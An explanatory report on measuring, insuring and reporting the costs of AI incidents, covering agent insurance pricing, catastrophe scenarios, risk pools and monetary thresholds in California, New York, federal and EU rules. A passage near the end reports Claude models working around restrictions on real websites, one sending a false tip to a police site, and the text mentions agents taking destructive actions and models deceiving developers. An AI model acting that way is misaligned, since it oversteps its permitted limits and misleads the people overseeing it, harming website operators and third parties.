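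A cyber insurer could argue that no outsider had broken in. The policyholder could reply that nobody had authorised the agent to use that token, and would have a better case if the policy covered accidental system failures as well as attacks. A property insurer would probably answer that data is not physical property, and a crime insurer that nobody stole anything. If customers sued, professional liability cover might apply, unless it excluded AI. Suing the suppliers might not recover the loss, since AI providers often disclaim responsibility for consequential losses. A policy that named AI agents and defined an unauthorised action would settle many of these disputes in advance.

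### Pricing an agent from its activity records

The same agent can cause far greater losses at a company that lets it move money than at one that only lets it read orders. Xu and colleagues therefore propose pricing each task an agent carries out for a particular customer, using a detailed record of its actions.

Their method first sorts the actions into classes, such as reading, deleting or making a payment. It then scores each action for how hard it is to undo, how far damage could spread, how uncertain the agent was, how late in the task it acted, and how clearly it caused the result. The score for irreversibility multiplies all the others, so an action that changes nothing adds no risk. Finally, the method combines the scores with the customer's assets and the terms of the policy:

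expected payment = chance of a claim × attribution × insured share × average payment after deductible and limit

Attribution measures, from 0 to 1, how clearly the record ties the loss to the agent. Suppose the chance of a claim is 2% and the average payment would be $200,000 before adjusting for attribution and the customer's share of the loss. If attribution is 0.8 and the customer bears 10% of the loss, the insurer expects to pay 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $200,000 = $2,880.

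In a simulation of 25,000 tasks, a single price for all customers differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average. Pricing from activity records reduced the error to $569. The single price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000–20,000 per task, while some financial companies paid up to $55,000 too little. If the overcharged customers leave, the insurer has to raise the price for those who stay, which drives out more of them.

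The $569 is weak evidence about real claims, because Xu and colleagues' own rules generated the losses that the price had to match. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 resulting labels, which suggests the rules are sensible but not that the dollar amounts are right. The researchers used 31 public cases to set the scale of the losses, and they acknowledge that their results are not ready for use as insurance rates.

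The risk score did less well in a test on 5,000 records from real coding agents. It ranked an unsuccessful task above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the same kind of record reached 68%, but its results would be harder to explain to a customer whose claim the insurer had refused.

The records may be more useful for preventing losses. On 1,000 coding tasks, the method required reviews only when the expected saving justified the cost. This cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, though the researchers also used their own rules to estimate those losses. The method matched a panel of AI reviewers while sending 19% of tasks for review, compared with the panel's 51%. Better pricing alone did not reduce these large losses, because it doesn't prevent an agent from taking destructive actions.

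The method assumes that past tasks resemble future ones. Xu and colleagues limit it to agents with a defined job and restricted permissions, and exclude agents that set their own goals. Even a restricted agent can change suddenly if its supplier replaces the underlying model, so an insurer would need to reprice or suspend cover after major updates.

### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

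Activity records can't show how much a disaster would cost if nothing like it has occurred. For such cases, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining detailed fiction with underwriting. One team writes scenarios of AI catastrophes, a separate team of underwriters estimates how likely and how costly each one is, and decision-makers combine the results. The teams then repeat the process, gradually adding to the list of imagined disasters.

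Insurers already estimate losses from specific terrorism scenarios. In 2024 a US government programme asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta scattered 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium in a light wind from the southwest. These details let an insurer look up which buildings and workers it covers in the affected area. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that the federal government should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

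The Atlanta exercise estimates what the attack would cost if it happened, but not how likely it is, so it is a precedent for only half of the method. For AI, the probability may well be harder to estimate than the cost. Suppose that a scenario requires five things to go wrong and would cost $20 billion.

| Chance of each step, given the steps before it | Chance of the whole scenario in a year | Expected annual loss |
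|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 3,125 | $6.4 million |
| 30% | 1 in 412 | $48.6 million |

A disagreement that looks modest at each step makes the final figure more than seven times as large. People also tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although each added condition makes the story less likely. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and underwriters independent of each other, which should help, but underwriters who have never seen an AI catastrophe have no claims to check their judgement against.

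Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model in which disasters arrive at a constant average rate and the size of each is independent of the rest. Neither assumption suits AI very well, since AI models improve quickly and one flaw can cause several disasters. They extend the model to risks that change over time. They can't include disasters that nobody has thought of, so their total will be too low unless they overestimate the disasters they do include.

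Even so, the exercise would be worth running for the cost estimates alone. An insurer that found it had covered 5,000 customers of the same AI model could lower its coverage limits before any failure, regardless of how likely one was.

### Losses too large for the market

Anthropic warned in the share prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity. It added that even the industry as a whole may lack the expertise to cover such an incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026) reports that the company's own policies may not provide "sufficient coverage" for the scale of the harm.

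Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that companies have a legal incentive to list every risk in a prospectus, and that Anthropic's list fills more than 90 pages. The warning is therefore not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Other disclosures show that ordinary cover already falls short. Sellers reports that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also given uncapped indemnities, promises to cover other parties' losses without an upper limit. An insurer would hesitate to make the same promise, for the reasons shown in the Pareto example.

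GovAI argues that the industry could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if it coordinates. Such limits would cover a failure many times the size of Vendor's, but not the worst scenarios. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. AIUC sells AI insurance, so the figure is better treated as an illustration than a forecast.

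Nuclear power is the usual model for losses too large for private insurers to cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large US reactor must buy private insurance, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to that amount and leaves Congress to decide what to do about losses above it.

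Members of a similar pool for AI could judge each other's safety better than most outside insurers could. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the leading AI companies, that would enforce standards and review incidents. Its members would have a financial reason to object to a competitor's carelessness.

But there are only a few leading AI companies, compared with more than 90 US reactors. If six developers shared a $100 billion loss equally, each would owe nearly $17 billion, and they would have to pay it just as investors were lowering their valuations of the whole industry. Insurance also depends on diversification, and a pool whose members use similar methods has little of it. Such a pool could reasonably cover losses of a few billion dollars, but larger ones would need a government backstop.

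A free backstop would weaken the companies' incentive to take care, because taxpayers would bear the worst outcomes while shareholders kept the profits. Cristian Trout, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes that the government require AI developers to pay a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk each developer poses. This is better than charging nothing, but the government would be pricing the part of the loss that private insurers avoid. In the Pareto example, changing the exponent altered the insurer's average payment by about a quarter but made the average amount above the limit eight times as large, so a fair fee for the backstop would also have to be eight times as large.

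## Which measures suit incident reports and legal thresholds

Several laws make a company's duty to report an AI incident depend partly on an amount of money, but the company may have only a few days to report, before anyone knows that amount. Insurers, by contrast, can wait for invoices before they pay a claim.

### The amounts in current rules

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most powerful AI models since January 2026. Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, or an act without human oversight that would be theft if a person did it.

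An incident can be reportable without meeting the $1 billion threshold. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025) describes as those relating to death, bodily injury, property damage or loss of control over a model. The threshold matters because one kind of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

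A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2* (2026) reproduces the exclusion as enacted. The exclusion is sensible because an ordinary day's trading could otherwise look like a catastrophe. At a company worth $3 trillion, a 0.03% fall in the share price is a loss of about $1 billion.

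It is less clear which other losses count. The California State Assembly analysis shows that the definition in an earlier draft covered damage to "rights in money or property", whereas the final version refers only to property. Stolen money is still property, so a $1 billion theft would presumably count in full, even though most of it is a transfer. Lost sales probably would not count, because a shop doesn't own sales it has yet to make.

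New York's RAISE Act uses the same amounts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists a separate section on loss of equity and gives January 1, 2027 as the law's effective date. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* says the law targets "worst-case outcomes, not routine misuse or isolated errors".

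The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would apply similar rules nationwide. It keeps the $1 billion threshold, includes "tangible or intangible property" and excludes "the loss of value of equity". LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill still in a House committee in September 2026. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that month that none of the AI bills that had left committee had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then.

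The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident sets no monetary threshold. It covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment, without specifying how much damage is serious. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, similarly criticize the definition's wording on health and fundamental rights because it gives developers nothing they can readily measure.

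EU rules for financial firms are much more specific. A firm must report an incident that affects critical services if it involves malicious access to systems or passes at least two of several thresholds. These include lasting more than 24 hours, affecting more than 10% of clients, and costing more than €100,000. For the cost threshold, the firm adds up the eight kinds of cost described earlier, including lost revenue, without subtracting recoveries.

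AI companies' own safety policies use far larger amounts. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage". It does not define economic damage. If the term included falls in share prices, the release of DeepSeek's R1 model would count as severe harm, because it took $593 billion off Nvidia's market value.

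| Rule | Amount | Transfers | Lost output | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | $1 billion | Not stated | Not stated | Excluded |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | $1 billion | Not stated | Not stated | Excluded |
| EU AI Act | None | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| EU financial rules | €100,000 per firm | Stolen funds count if the firm is liable | Lost revenue counts | Not listed |
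| US investor-materiality test | None | If important to investors | If important to investors | If important to investors |
| OpenAI's framework | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Under the American definitions, the damage that counts towards the threshold can also exceed the damage a model adds. Suppose criminals use a model to help carry out a cyberattack that does $1.2 billion of damage, and they would have done $900 million without it. The model added $300 million, but if it "materially contributed" to the attack, the whole $1.2 billion counts. The definitions apply a counterfactual test only to information, by excluding risks from information that people could easily have found elsewhere.

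### Vendor's failure under two of the rules

Vendor's customers spent $60 million on repairs and paid $40 million to strangers by mistake. On a broad reading of California's definition, that is $100 million in property losses, a tenth of the $1 billion threshold. Adding all $200 million of missed sales would bring the total to only $300 million. The $2 billion fall in Vendor's shares would take the total past the threshold, but the law excludes it. It is also unclear whether an agent that sends money to the wrong account by mistake has committed theft, so California would almost certainly receive no report.

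Now suppose that the 1,000 customers are financial firms in the EU, that each suffered an equal share of the losses, and that a dollar equals a euro.

| What each firm counts | Cost | Above €100,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | €60,000 | No |
| Repairs and wrong payments | €100,000 | No, exactly at the threshold |
| The same, plus margin on sales never recaptured | €156,000 | Yes |
| The same, plus the full price of all missed sales | €300,000 | Yes |

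The result depends entirely on lost revenue, which the EU rules include. The failure lasted two days, so each firm would also meet the duration threshold. If the agent supported a critical service, all 1,000 firms would have to report a major incident in the EU, while the same failure would produce no reports in California.

A supervisor who added up the last row would get €300 million, nearly four times the $80 million social cost. The reports would help find the failure, but their total would be higher than its cost to the economy.

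### A hundred billion dollars in small losses

California's threshold applies to a single incident, but many AI-assisted crimes are small and numerous. Lukosiute and colleagues used surveys to estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide. They calculated that a 20% rise driven by AI would add $100 billion a year, a 2% rise $10 billion and a 0.2% rise $1 billion.

At the FBI's average loss of about $20,700 per complaint, $100 billion in losses would represent nearly five million separate crimes, none of them close to $1 billion. A rise in ordinary fraud could therefore cost $100 billion in one year without meeting California's definition. That total is ten times the high-end estimate of $10 billion for WannaCry, the ransomware attack that spread around the world in 2017.

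Replacing "single incident" with an annual total would not solve the problem, because the uncertainty in estimates of cybercrime is much larger than the rise. EU financial rules partly solve it by making each firm combine repeated incidents that share a root cause. This works when one firm sees all the incidents, but not when a scammer uses the same AI model against a million people who bank with different companies.

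Gomez and colleagues would apply the same grouping to AI. Their example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. A regulator who assessed each image separately might never find enough harm to meet a threshold for severe harm, even though the images had an obvious common cause.

Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT, so a change in the rate would be better evidence of harm than the count. Gomez and colleagues propose that regulators set a tolerance, as banks do for fraud losses, and require a report when the rate exceeds it.

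Suppose the usual rate is 7 users in 10,000, and a company must report if it stays above 9 for a month. If a new model raised the rate to 10 for that long, the company would have to report it, and nobody would need to put a dollar value on a psychotic episode. But the rate could also rise because more people with existing symptoms started using the model, so the report should prompt an investigation rather than count as proof of harm. The companies also hold nearly all the data, and without an agreed definition, each could choose a baseline that suits it.

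### What company filings record

Two studies from 2026 found very little usable information on incident costs in company filings. Filings would otherwise be a convenient source, because companies can face legal liability for false statements in them.

In the study by Allmendinger and colleagues, half of the 1,901 incidents belonged to a type of risk the company never disclosed, but that share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For system failures, the undisclosed share fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. For harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes and the distribution of power, it fell only from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

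The gap in coverage between system failures (67%) and these social harms (2%) also appears within individual companies. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the relevant risk in advance for 66% of its system failures and none of its social harms. Randomly shuffling the types of risk among each company's incidents gave advance disclosure for 29% of social harms, compared with 1% in the actual data.

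A company can disclose a type of risk without mentioning that the harm has happened. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked whether companies disclosed specific incidents. They matched 307 of 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 US-listed companies and searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the following 12 months. They then sorted the incidents by the most specific disclosure they found.

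| Tier | What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| 2 | A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| 3 | General language about the technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| 4 | Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The 90.6% and the half that Allmendinger and colleagues found come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable. Chincholikar and Chawla's third tier includes language that matches either the technology or the harm. Only 84 of those 278 incidents matched both, which is 27% of the full sample. The two studies' results are close for the share of incidents that companies reported themselves, which was 1.7% in the larger sample.

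The second tier is the least reliable because another coder placed all three of its incidents in other tiers. Reclassifying them would still leave five to seven incidents with any specific disclosure. The sample is also too small to show whether companies disclose severe incidents more often. They disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 limited ones.

Chincholikar and Chawla do not claim that companies broke the law, and many of these incidents may have been too small to matter to investors. Whether an incident matters to investors depends on the company's size. A $100 million cost would be 4% of annual profit for a company that earns $2.5 billion and 0.1% for one that earns $100 billion, even if the victims suffered the same harm.

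The filings gave a dollar amount for only two of the 307 incidents, and neither amount measured the harm to victims. Zillow reported about $304 million in write-downs on its houses. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its robotaxi business. The pedestrian whom a Cruise car dragged reportedly received $8–12 million. A database built from filings would have a cost for about one incident in 150, and that cost would mostly reflect the company's decision to shrink or close a business.

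Unlisted companies are missing altogether. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI alone had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

Filings can be more useful when the law requires specific facts. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, even if investors didn't consider those records important. A similar rule for AI could require companies to report the number of injuries and affected users, whether or not the harm had reduced profits.

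### Should money trigger a report?

A money threshold helps keep trivial incidents out. Public databases have no such threshold. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news reports about AI, while the AI Incident Database and a similar repository called AIAAIC rely on people to select and describe cases. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. They include a $13,000 extortion scam that used a cloned voice, a robotaxi that caught fire after driving over a firework, and a deadly strike on an Iranian school that reportedly involved an AI targeting system.

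These databases preserve cases that would otherwise be lost, but their counts are poor evidence of how often incidents happen. Atherton explains that a group of incidents from Kosovo entered the database partly because he had searched the local press there. Some other new entries describe events from several years earlier. Few of the titles mention money, and the amounts range from about $2,000 lost by one man to $75 million in proceeds linked to several scam networks. Because the first figure covers one crime and the second covers many, their average would not be meaningful.

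A regulator can't investigate every $13,000 scam, so a minimum amount is reasonable for purely financial harm. A minimum works badly as the only trigger for a report, because costs are so uncertain at first. The FRONTIER Act would require reports within 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Three days after the failure, Vendor's customers might know how much they had sent to strangers, but not how much of it they would get back or how many of their missed sales they would recover later.

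If a company thinks the damage could be between $50 million and $2 billion, it can choose a low estimate and avoid reporting under a rule with a $1 billion threshold without lying outright. EU financial firms have less room to do this because they must also report costs that are "likely to exceed" €100,000. Regulators could go further and require a report whenever the top of an honest range exceeds the threshold. This would produce some false alarms, but they do less harm than missing a serious incident.

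Even an accurate cost estimate understates how serious a near miss is, because the actual cost is low. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. The direct cost may have been a few minutes of someone's time, but a model that works around restrictions could do far more damage with access to a payment system.

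The FRONTIER Act would handle some of these cases better than a money threshold does. Three of its four triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows greatly increased risk. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so it is unclear whether working around a restriction on one website would qualify. Under SB 53, the theft of weights counts only if it leads to injury or damage, so the state might not hear about a stolen model until somebody had used it to cause harm.

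### Eight criteria instead of one amount

The framework by Gomez and colleagues has eight questions for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. They considered making economic loss a criterion of its own but rejected the idea because it would exclude harms that aren't financial.

| Criterion | Question | Needs a cost estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | Did AI contribute to the incident? | No |
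| Scope | Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military use? | No |
| Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a mass-casualty weapon, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | No |
| Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? | No |
| Category and severity | What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe? | Sometimes |
| Spread | Does containing the harm require international cooperation? | No |
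| Irreversibility | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? | No |
| Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a fault that affects other systems? | No |

California's definition combines severity with a short list of dangerous conduct but does not include patterns. EU financial rules use severity, patterns and cross-border effects as criteria. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require companies to report near misses.

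The researchers tried their framework on ten incidents. Five qualified for international coordination and two for a lower-level alert, and three were discarded. One of the two alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers had reached its exposed database in under three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm had occurred, so a threshold based on dollar losses would probably have missed the incident.

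The result is encouraging, but the test was weak because the designers chose the incidents and judged the outcomes themselves. They also had trouble rating severity. The Grok images and the psychological harm to chatbot users reached only level 3 of 5 in several categories, and the framework requires level 4. It has no rule for combining ratings across categories, such as a 3 for distress and a 3 for loss of dignity. The designers escalated both cases after treating many small harms as one incident, which was probably right but depended on their judgement. Dollar amounts, by contrast, can be added across categories, even if the prices for distress and dignity are rough.

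The framework also discards most governance failures. One test case was an allegation that OpenAI did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged the violent conversations of a user who later carried out a school shooting. The researchers discarded it because AI was a means of detecting the danger, not a cause of it. A case in which an AI company invented its revenue would also fail the causation test. The investor-materiality test is a better trigger for that kind of failure because shareholders are the main victims.

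### A record that can change

Regulators can require a company to report when certain events occur, such as a loss of control, and then ask about money in the report. The cost section of the incident report needs a separate field for each kind of loss, a range for each amount, the name or type of party that bears the loss, and a date. The table shows how Vendor's record might look at two points in time. The early ranges are invented, except for the change in market value, which is the 95% interval calculated earlier.

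| Field | Who bears the loss | After three days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Customers | $20–150 million | $60 million |
| Payments to strangers | Customers | $30–50 million | $40 million |
| Payments recovered | | Unknown | $25 million |
| Revenue from missed sales | Customers | $100–300 million | $200 million |
| Missed sales made later | | Unknown | $60 million |
| Missed sales made by rivals | | Unknown | $90 million |
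| Deaths and injuries | | None known | None |
| Change in Vendor's market value | Shareholders | $3.36 billion loss to $0.56 billion gain | Unchanged |

A reader can use the last column and the 40% margin on sales to calculate the customers' private loss of $131 million or the social cost of $80 million. The early figures give a rough range for the social cost of $20 million to $270 million. The low end assumes that customers lost no sales permanently and repairs cost $20 million. The high end assumes that repairs cost $150 million and $300 million in sales never happened anywhere. Even the high end is far below $1 billion. The market value is listed separately because part of it reflects compensation that customers may receive.

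A regulator should keep early estimates after better ones arrive. If first estimates average twice the final cost, analysts can adjust the next one downward. Publishing a broad cost band at first would also help, since the Cyber Monitoring Centre's category for the Jaguar Land Rover attack proved more reliable than its estimate in pounds.

Each record should also include a common incident number, so that a national total does not count both Vendor's compensation and the customer losses it covers. The record should state the baseline used to measure losses, such as the agent working correctly or staff doing the job by hand. For a near miss, an estimate of what could have happened should be recorded in a separate field from realized losses.

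EU financial firms already report incidents in stages, with an early notice, an update within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. This schedule suits an outage better than a lawsuit, which may take years, so an AI incident record would need updates for longer. The record could eventually include insurers' paid claims as a check on companies' cost estimates.

Companies will be reluctant to report an honest upper estimate if a customer's lawyer can quote it in court. The FRONTIER Act would set up a confidential channel for incident reports and let companies amend what they submit, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). Confidentiality should produce franker estimates, but it prevents outsiders from checking them. A regulator could reduce that problem by publishing the final amounts for each kind of loss once any lawsuits are over.
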